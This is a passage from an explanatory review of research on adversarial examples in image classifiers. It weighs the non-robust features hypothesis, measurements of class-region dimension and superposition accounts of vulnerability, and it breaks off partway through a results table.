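The reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the paper's boldest sentence, which called the vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". A footnote in the paper did allow for other causes. The claims that such features exist and that standard attacks exploit them survived the exchange, but it is still unclear how much of the vulnerability these features explain. Oscar Deniz, a researcher at the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha, told Communications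 of the ACM that the problem lay in current forms of machine learning and was "not in the data". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), whose title adapts the original paper's, attributes the vulnerability to the way networks store features.

### Leaks from the first network

Two other comments questioned whether the relabelling experiment measured what it seemed to. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn a good deal from unaltered images with wrong labels. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network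 trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace described all of this, including the original experiment, as distillation, the training of one network to imitate another. The labels come from a network trained on correctly labeled data, so they carry some of what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this. They argued that the new network must be picking up the same features as the old one, not copying its weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. If those features did not predict the class in real photographs, imitation would not have produced an accurate network. Nakkiran's perturbations support this last point. His labels also matched the attacked network's answers, yet a new network trained on his data learned nothing useful.

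Wallace's result means that learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove that there are invisible features. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, which people can also see. The argument for invisible features depends on the perturbation being small.

Gabriel Goh pointed out in a comment titled *Robust Feature Leakage* that even this does not quite rule out learning from visible features. Suppose a visible feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. When the target labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. Pushing it 0.1 towards the target in every image creates a weak but consistent link, which a new network can learn. Fixed targets avoid the problem, because the visible feature is then strongly linked to the wrong label and a push of 0.1 cannot reverse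 that link. The 43.7% in the fixed version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% in the random one.

Engstrom and colleagues also cited the fixed version as evidence that networks can rely more on invisible features than on visible ones, but this is not always the case. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD, networks relied slightly more on the invisible features with the ℓ2 attack, but clearly more on the visible ones with the ℓ∞ attack.

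The definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism from Nakkiran, who called it vacuous. Given any robust feature, one can construct a function that agrees with it on every natural image but takes the opposite value at a point very close to each one. This function is as useful as the original feature but completely fragile, so every dataset has non-robust features. Goh (2019) made a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* by combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The combination counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing.

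Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition includes patterns that mix a useful part with a useless one, but argued that such mixtures could not explain their results. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the relabelled images would therefore learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class, and would fail on the test set. The networks did much better than chance, so at least some of the fragile patterns must predict the class by themselves.

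### Other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues proposed a stricter test. A feature that is really informative about images, they reasoned, should help a network learn in other ways than by matching pictures to labels. They tried three methods that use no labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches;
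- diffusion, in which it learns to remove noise.

They used each of the four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, to train networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, made by the procedures of Ilyas and colleagues. To measure what a network had learned, they froze it, trained a linear classifier on its outputs, and divided that classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, non-robust features retained about 65% of ordinary accuracy in supervised learning but less than 15% in contrastive learning and diffusion.

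Networks that learn without labels have their own non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted these features from one such network, trained contrastively, another contrastive network reached 60% accuracy with them, but a supervised network reached only 19%. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks that learned in different ways. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of learning, not "real" features of images.

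That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A pattern can predict the class very well and still be nearly useless for reconstructing a picture. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ predicts the class better but accounts for only about 2% of the total squared size of the data, so a network trained to reconstruct the points could ignore it and add very little error. Contrastive learning may miss faint patterns for a different reason, since it trains a network to disregard heavy cropping and recolouring, which may erase them. The experiments do show that non-robust features are much less versatile than the features people recognise. They also make it unlikely that the data alone determine which fragile patterns a network will use.

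### Object shapes in averaged perturbations

A perturbation usually looks like coloured static, as do the non-robust features that Li and colleagues extracted. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that part of this static was noise specific to each network, which obscured something people could recognise. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they attacked 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

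In attacks that accepted any wrong label, the averaged perturbation looked like a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong label, the average tended to contain features of that class instead.

The researchers enhanced the averaged perturbations to make them easier to see, showed them to people without the photographs, and asked which of the 20 classes each one came from. People chose correctly 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network that had not contributed to the average, classified 56% correctly, compared with 5.5% for perturbations made in the usual way, with a single network.

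The shapes also cause much of the networks' loss of accuracy. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, the averaged perturbations reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the part outside the outline, accuracy was between 61% and 69%.

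This complicates the idea that networks use patterns that people cannot see. At least some of what an attack changes is the same shark that a person sees, but the network is more sensitive to the change. Changing the shark's contrast by 0.02 can be enough to change a network's answer, even though people still see a shark.

This result is limited because averaging keeps what the 270 networks have in common and cancels the rest. An attacker with access to one network can use all of its peculiarities, and Nakkiran's perturbations consisted almost entirely of such peculiarities. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out other causes.

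### Real properties or artefacts

Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, used these experiments to challenge the overfitting consensus in 2020. Nakkiran's black and white images had already shown that overfitting can make a network fragile even when nothing in the data contributes to the fragility, so the consensus was more incomplete than mistaken. Buckner was mainly interested in what should replace it, and in whether a pattern that predicts the class is a property of the world if no person can see it.

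He compared the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so past observation supports both descriptions equally, but they imply different colors for emeralds after t. Goodman could find no reason to prefer "green" except that people have long used it. Similarly, visible and invisible features both fit the photographs that a network was trained on, and they imply different labels only when someone makes an adversarial example.

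W. V. Quine had answered Goodman by appealing to evolution: some properties strike us as natural because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. By this standard, non-robust features are unnatural, since people do not notice them. But Buckner points out that Quine's argument supports trusting the properties we notice without giving any reason to distrust the others. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity. A network without this sense might find patterns that science could use. Buckner's example is protein folding, where the program AlphaFold made better predictions than human experts and may have relied on complex patterns spread over the whole molecule.

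Buckner proposes that the debate overlooked a third possibility besides signal and noise, the artefact. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him the jagged visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

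However, a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, and those contrasts may explain why a mating display works. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares, for example, are not artefacts when a film director adds them for effect.

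*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) questions whether a network's answers to adversarial examples are mistakes at all. If the features do predict the class, people may fail to use them only because human perception is less acute, and calling the network's answer a mistake may reflect a bias towards our own abilities. The paper also cites evidence that people can often guess which label a network will give. The argument is more convincing as a defence of the features than of the answers. A watermark is a reliable sign of a genuine banknote, but a cashier who accepts a forgery because of its watermark has still made a mistake. Similarly, the altered photograph of a panda still showed a panda, so "gibbon" was the wrong answer even if the alteration added faint evidence for it.

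To separate artefacts from real properties, Buckner suggests finding out which design and training choices produce each kind of feature. Engineers did this with the checkerboard patterns that used to spoil computer-generated images. They traced the patterns to a single operation and removed them. Buckner also suggests asking whether changing a feature gives any control over what it predicts, unlike treating the migraine, which would not have altered the forest.

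His remaining suggestion is triangulation, an idea from sociology. When no single method is fully trustworthy, a result that appears under several methods is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Non-robust features pass this test only in part. Supervised networks of different designs can learn from the same non-robust features, which suggests that these features are not a quirk of one design. But Li and colleagues found that the features lose most of their usefulness when the kind of learning changes.

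## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The experiments with relabelled and rebuilt images all began with photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise from how networks classify the rest of pixel space, where images look like static. On their account, an ordinary network confidently assigns so many images to each class, most of them meaningless to people, that every photograph is close to some member of every class.

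This version of the hypothesis uses the size of regions to explain both of its claims. The panda is near the network's gibbon region because that region spreads through the whole cube. People still see a panda because the set of pictures they would call a gibbon is small and far away. The argument therefore depends on how one measures size in 3,072 dimensions.

### Measuring a region by its spread

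A network's perceptual manifold for a class c is the set of all images that it assigns to c with a probability above a threshold p₀:

{x in the cube : p(c | x) > p₀}.

For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 0.9. Nobody can list the images in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it. They started from an image of random noise and calculated how to change each pixel value to raise the log-probability of the class. They took a small step in that direction, set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and repeated these steps until the probability passed the threshold. The procedure resembles a PGD attack, but it starts from noise and doesn't limit how much the image can change. They ran the procedure up to a million times for each class.

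They then estimated the dimension of the cloud of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions with a total variance of 12 have variances of 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 144/48, or 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction holds most of the variance. If they are 12, 0 and 0, it is 1. The ratio is therefore an approximate count of directions, and those with little variance add little to it.

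The other estimate, from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017), uses only the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The number of points within a distance r grows as r^d in d dimensions, so when d is large the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). Half of the ratios are therefore above 2 on a line, above 1.035 in 20 dimensions, and above 1.0014 in 500. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives d.

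Unlike the participation ratio, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension accounts for a surface's curvature. Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 for 2,500 points on a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. But the estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found that their estimate was still rising at a million samples, and they report their figures for networks as lower bounds.

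### Thousands of dimensions against twenty

For photographs, both measures gave small numbers. For the regions that ordinary networks assign to a class, both gave very large ones.

| Network and images | Dimensions of pixel space | Participation ratio: class region | Participation ratio: photographs | Two-nearest-neighbour: class region | Two-nearest-neighbour: photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
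| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If a network's cat region has thousands more dimensions than the set of cat photographs, that region should contain exponentially many images that no person would call a cat. The samples from ordinary networks are consistent with this, since they look like noise whatever the class.

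CLIP is a useful comparison because it has no fixed list of classes. It is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers, trained so that the lists for a matching image and caption point in similar directions. The researchers defined a caption's region as all images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to that caption, where 1 means the same direction. This threshold is strict, since photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. CLIP's cat region therefore excludes ordinary photographs of cats and contains only images that score higher against the caption than they do.

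As a control, they used the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The region for this nonsense had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. This could mean that CLIP sets aside as much of pixel space for a meaningless string as for a real concept, or that the measurement responds mainly to something all the samples share, such as their origin in noise.

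### Eighteen networks compared

If oversized regions cause the vulnerability, networks that resist attack should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by resistance to attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension by both measures, although nobody had trained them to. ImageNet networks showed the same trend in the participation ratio. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 150. Both figures are far below those for an ordinary network but still many times those for photographs.

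The averages hide large differences between classes. The researchers show samples from four of the networks, with the classes in order of dimension:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratios of class regions | Classes with recognisable samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 | None |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) at the low end | Horse, dog |
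| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) at the low end | Deer, dog, horse |

The paper's search starts from static and has no photograph to copy. For the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions, it can still produce a recognisable animal, such as a horse. For other classes in the same networks, the resulting images still look like noise.

The second row is harder to fit to the theory. The network's robust accuracy of 43% is more than halfway from that of an ordinary network to that of the best one shown, but its frog region has a participation ratio of 3,016, hardly lower than in a network with no robustness. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust unless the dimension of its regions falls to that of human concepts. That may be true of complete robustness, but this network evidently became partly robust with almost no reduction in dimension.

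A region can have a lower dimension without lying along the directions in which photographs vary. When the researchers compared the leading directions of each region with those of natural images, the overlap was only slightly above chance, even in the most robust networks. They also measured how the samples' contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so coarse shapes dominate. In samples from ordinary networks, power was the same at every frequency, as in white noise. Samples from more robust networks came closer to the natural pattern without reaching it.

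### From dimension to distance

High dimension matters to an attacker only if it brings the region close. Salvatore and colleagues show how this could happen, using a model in which the region is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in a D-dimensional cube.

1. The squared difference between a random image and the centre averages 1/6 per coordinate, as it does for any two random points.
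2. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions. An image has to cover the whole difference in each of them, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance.
3. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid is treated as a ball of radius R, the root mean square of its radii, the image has to cover only √(d/6) − R, or nothing if it is already inside.

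The expected squared distance is therefore about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The researchers drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's region. This makes the mean of the squared radii 372 and R about 19.3.

| | d = 20 | d = 3,060 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions in which the region has no width | 508.7 | 2.0 |
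| Directions in which it has width | 0 | 10.9 |
| Squared distance from the formula | 508.7 | 12.9 |
| Squared distance stated in the paper | about 500 | about 50 |

The paper's value of 50 is for a region of full dimension. The formula gives only about 11 for that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball. A random image often lies outside the ellipsoid along its shorter axes even when it is well inside along the longer ones. Solving for the true nearest point at d = 3,060 gives about 53.

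Both values are much smaller than 512, the average squared distance between two random points, which supports the intuition that a region with enough dimensions is near everything. But neither is small enough to explain an attack. A squared distance of 50 is a length of 7.1, about four times the maximum of 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. Real attacks need even less than that maximum, since a length of 0.25 was enough to fool Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network on almost every image.

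The formula also shows that the distance depends on a region's width as well as its dimension. If d stays at 3,060 but the ellipsoid has a radius of 1 in every direction, the squared distance rises to about 468, nearly as large as for a 20-dimensional region. A region must therefore be wide in almost every direction to be near everything.

Distances in real networks are better evidence than the model. Salvatore and colleagues recorded how far each search moved from its random starting image, an upper limit on the distance from that image to the region. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. For the class "truck", they repeated the searches from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter, and the networks ranked in much the same order. In ordinary networks, images therefore seem to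 lie very close to others that the network confidently classifies as trucks, as the hypothesis predicts.

The confident regions of robust networks can be some 600 away in squared distance, but the network with 71.07% robust accuracy still mislabels nearly 29% of test images when attacks can move an image a squared distance of only about 3. That figure includes some images it mislabels without any attack. Most of the errors probably lie outside the regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured, because robust accuracy counts wrong labels at any confidence, while the regions contain only images above 90% confidence. The size of these regions could therefore explain the weakness of ordinary networks but explain little about the attacks that succeed against the best defences.

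### Dimension in the strict sense

A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values. If it gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it gives every image within some small distance a probability above 90%. The region therefore contains a small ball around each of its points, so strictly it has all 3,072 dimensions. Despite its name, a perceptual manifold is not a thin sheet like the data manifold. This holds for the most robust network as well as the weakest. The figures of 3,060 and 250 measure how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, not the region's strict dimension.

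A region can also be widely spread and have little volume. A cube with sides of 0.9 has a participation ratio of 3,072, the highest possible, but it occupies only about one part in 10^141 of the full cube. The regions of different classes cannot overlap, because two probabilities above 0.9 would add up to more than 1, so the ten classes of CIFAR-10 each fill on average at most a tenth of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that a region "fills up nearly all of image space" can therefore hold only in the sense that the region comes close to nearly every point. A web of thin threads, for instance, can do that with very little volume.

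The choice of threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Robust networks are less confident, typically assigning 60% to 70% probability to the correct class on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. A 90% threshold therefore includes most photographs that an ordinary network gets right, but only those images on which a robust network is unusually confident. Some of the fall in dimension may come from this stricter selection. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much.

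### Samples that began as noise

The largest figures may describe the starting noise more than the network. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the participation ratio comes out too low when samples are few. The page for their software, PyPI's *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, gives an approximate rule, which for samples that include every pixel value becomes

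1/measured ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/true.

Uniform noise in the CIFAR-10 cube has a true participation ratio of 3,072. With a million samples, the rule gives a measured value of about 3,063. In the 150,528 dimensions of ImageNet pictures it gives about 130,800. The reported figures for ordinary networks were about 3,060 and over 130,000, so a million untouched noise images would have scored almost the same. (The calculation assumes a million samples for ImageNet too. CLIP's figure for full-size images is slightly higher than it allows, and its figure for small images is clearly lower.)

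The result still shows that the network's region passes near almost every noise image. Only because of this could the searches end so close to where they began, which is why the samples kept the spread of the noise. But this is a finding about distance, and a region made of small specks scattered evenly through the cube would have given the same participation ratio as an unbroken one. If the searches had started from single-colour images, which differ from one another in only three directions, short searches would have produced samples with far less spread from the same region.

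The two predictions Salvatore and colleagues confirmed, about dimension and about distance, are therefore not independent. Short searches preserve the spread of the noise, which produces a high dimension. In a network where searches must go further, the samples have more opportunity to collect around shared patterns, which lowers the dimension. Dimension and distance would be somewhat correlated even if dimension had no influence on distance.

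### An earlier measurement with the opposite sign

Two of the three researchers had previously measured class regions with a method that does not depend on noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of one class and chose d random directions. They searched for an image of another class by changing the first image only along those directions, by as much as necessary. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. So if a search in d random directions reliably reaches the other class's region, that region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d.

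Here "reliably" meant reaching a probability of 50%. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class, which gives each region an effective dimension above 3,000. Photographs of one class scored about 4.5 on the same measure, so starting from noise does not fully explain the large gap between class regions and photographs. The measure also depends on how wide a region looks from the starting image, so a region scores higher if it is larger or closer.

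Fort and colleagues, however, concluded that more robust models have higher-dimensional regions, which is nearly the reverse of the 2026 conclusion. They trained networks of 11 widths from 15 random starting points each, and tested two classes. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to the 15 kinds of damage in a standard set of corrupted images. Dimensions were also higher in wider networks and those with larger training sets, and lower in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

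The two results can both be right. The earlier one compares networks trained in the ordinary way and tests them on random damage, while the later one ranks networks by their resistance to chosen perturbations. They also measure dimension differently. But together they show that lower dimension does not always mean greater robustness. A network can have low-dimensional regions because it has learned something close to human categories, or because it has learned nothing general, as when it is trained on shuffled labels.

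The correlation across the 18 networks also doesn't show whether smaller regions make a network more robust. Training against attacks might protect a network by shrinking these regions. It might instead protect the network by pushing the nearest boundary away from each photograph, with smaller confident regions as a side effect. To find out which, researchers would have to shrink the regions without training on attacks and see whether robust accuracy rose.

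### How large the human region is

For the human side of the comparison, Salvatore and colleagues define the human perceptual manifold as the natural images that people would confidently place in a class, and they measure it using the photographs in a dataset. They report a participation ratio of about 10 for CIFAR-10 classes, whereas an appendix to the earlier paper by Fort and colleagues gives 260, which would match the most robust networks. The figure of 260 cannot be right, because the same appendix reports that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance in a class, which limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

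The more serious difficulty is that the researchers searched the whole cube for any image the network would accept, but for people they counted only photographs. People also recognise many pictures that no dataset of photographs contains, such as drawings, collages and damaged prints.

People still see a cat after faint grain is added to a photograph of one. The grain can point in any direction, so the region of images that people call a cat also has full dimension in the strict sense. Such grain can raise the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a flat plane, and the estimate climbed above 2 once the sample was large enough for the noise to affect the distances between neighbours. Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio, but strong noise can raise it even when people can still see the cat clearly. Suppose a picture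 of 224 by 224 pixels contains a cat photograph 56 pixels wide and high, with random static everywhere else. If the photograph's values vary as much as the static does, a collection of such pictures has a participation ratio of about 5,000, compared with 20 for the photographs alone.

People would still say "cat" to every one of them. A figure of 5,000 is well short of 130,000, and people would not say "cat" to the pure static that ordinary networks classify as one. The mismatch is therefore real, but its size is much less certain than comparing 20 with 130,000 suggests. Measuring it properly would require searching for the limits of what people call a cat, as the gradient search does for a network, because photographs alone don't show those limits.

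## Overlapping features inside the network, and why attacks transfer

In the last version of the hypothesis, a photograph's classification is easy to change because the directions that represent features inside the network overlap. A change along one direction also affects the features whose directions overlap with it, and an attacker can combine many of these effects. The size of a class region in pixel space does not explain how the network's own calculations create this weakness.

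### Three features in two dimensions

The idea of overlapping features comes from interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a network represents as a direction in activation space. The stronger the property, the further the activations move in that direction. A space with n dimensions can fit at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

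Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, with directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ at 120 degrees to one another. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A later layer reads the strength of feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum covers every other feature i.

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, each overlap vⱼ·vᵢ is −½, so the readout of feature 1 is a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero, turns these into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read at half strength.

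Superposition therefore works well as long as features are sparse, with most of them absent from most inputs. But an attacker can create combinations that natural inputs rarely contain. For example, they can weaken feature 1 by 0.1 without changing it directly, by adding 0.1 to each of the other two.

### Adding up small pushes

When a network has many features, small overlaps can add up to a large effect. If an attacker changes each feature i by δᵢ, and that feature's overlap with the target is cᵢ, the target's readout changes by the sum of the products δᵢcᵢ. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same linear argument about pixels.

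If 100 features are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.2. Suppose an attacker can change the features by a total ℓ2 length of 0.1. Changing only the target feature raises its readout by 0.1. The best attack changes the target by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 features by about 0.009, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with the target. Ignoring the ReLU, the readout then rises by 0.224, and four fifths of that rise comes from features unrelated to the target.

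Elhage and colleagues tested for this effect in networks that compress a list of features into a few units and then rebuild the list. Making the features sparser led the networks to use more superposition. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to attacks a tenth as long as the average input more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Unlike a weakness caused by overfitting, this one would remain even with unlimited training data, because overlapping directions would still be the best solution for sparse inputs. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

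In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a gradient attack. They trained 30 networks, each at a different level of sparsity, to compress 100 features into 20 units. Vulnerability, measured by the error in the rebuilt list, again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

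They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. This adversarial training is a useful check because it doesn't change the test inputs, whereas changing the sparsity does. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

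They also argue that the damage compounds, since each layer passes its false activations to the next. If every layer multiplied a push by 2.24, as in the example above, and nothing damped it, ten layers would multiply it by about 3,000. Real networks do damp small activations, so this only illustrates how a tiny change could grow.

### Indirect evidence from image networks

Nobody has a true list of the features in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not count directly how many share each dimension. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of learned directions, using only a few at a time. They trained these autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, a fairly small ImageNet network. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5.

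The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another cause. But a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

Adversarial images also activated more of the learned directions than ordinary images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack works through many features at once. But the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

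In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different result using a different measure. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted "effective features" by how evenly the learned directions share the activity. Ten directions with equal shares count as ten, but if one has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, the ten count as about 1.6.

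Adversarial training sometimes increases the number of effective features, which should not happen if it works by reducing superposition. In networks that sorted small images into ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, but with only two classes it rose, sometimes doubling. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose as much as fourfold. Wider networks gained more effective features.

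This counts against the simple prediction that a robust network has to represent fewer features. It is weaker evidence against interference itself, because neither measure captures the angles between features. A layer could store more features and still be more robust if the ones that affect the answer were closer to perpendicular. But because the interference account allows adversarial training to either raise or lower superposition, it is hard to test by counting features.

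Attacks might also use internal properties other than overlap. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, tend to turn a layer's activations towards directions that the next step of the calculation almost erases. Of the three models they attacked, the one with the largest share of such directions gave the most degraded answers. These attacks make the network lose information about the picture, rather than adding false information as interference does.

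### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they knew every feature and could work out the correct answer after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, mostly zeros, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes, with m smaller than k. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same, a condition that some of the theorems about high dimension don't include.

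The best attack follows in three steps.

1. The network turns an input x into activations h = Wx, and the score of class c is w_c·h, where w_c is that class's direction.
2. A perturbation δ therefore changes the gap between the scores of classes k and j by (wₖ − wⱼ)·Wδ.
3. For a given ℓ2 length, this change is largest when δ points in the direction Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

After training, the evidence for each class enters the activations along roughly the same direction the network uses to read it out. The attacker should therefore change the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ), which depends only on how much wᵢ overlaps with wₖ and wⱼ.

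For instance, suppose a network represents classes 1 and 2 with perpendicular directions, and class 3 with a direction halfway between them. The best attack for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both and the two effects cancel. Now turn class 3 by 90 degrees, so that it lies 45 degrees from class 1 and 135 degrees from class 2. For every unit by which the same attack lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2, it lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41, so the class that changes most is neither the old answer nor the new one. Both networks have three features in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension does not distinguish them.

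The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions scored zero. Close agreement was expected, because the formula for a linear network is the gradient of the score gap, and PGD follows gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached only 0.55 in the largest network. The result is useful because the overlaps between features explain the values in the gradient.

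Removing superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. The only way to change its answer was to change which class really had the most evidence. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell:

| Size of the network's layer | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
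| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot fully explain the fragility, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while only six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0%. Having more classes could still make the task more fragile by itself, since the two highest totals will tend to be closer together.

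### The same test on photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the overlaps between class directions with how much the perturbation pushed each class's score. They left out the original and final classes, whose scores the attack has to change anyway.

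| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
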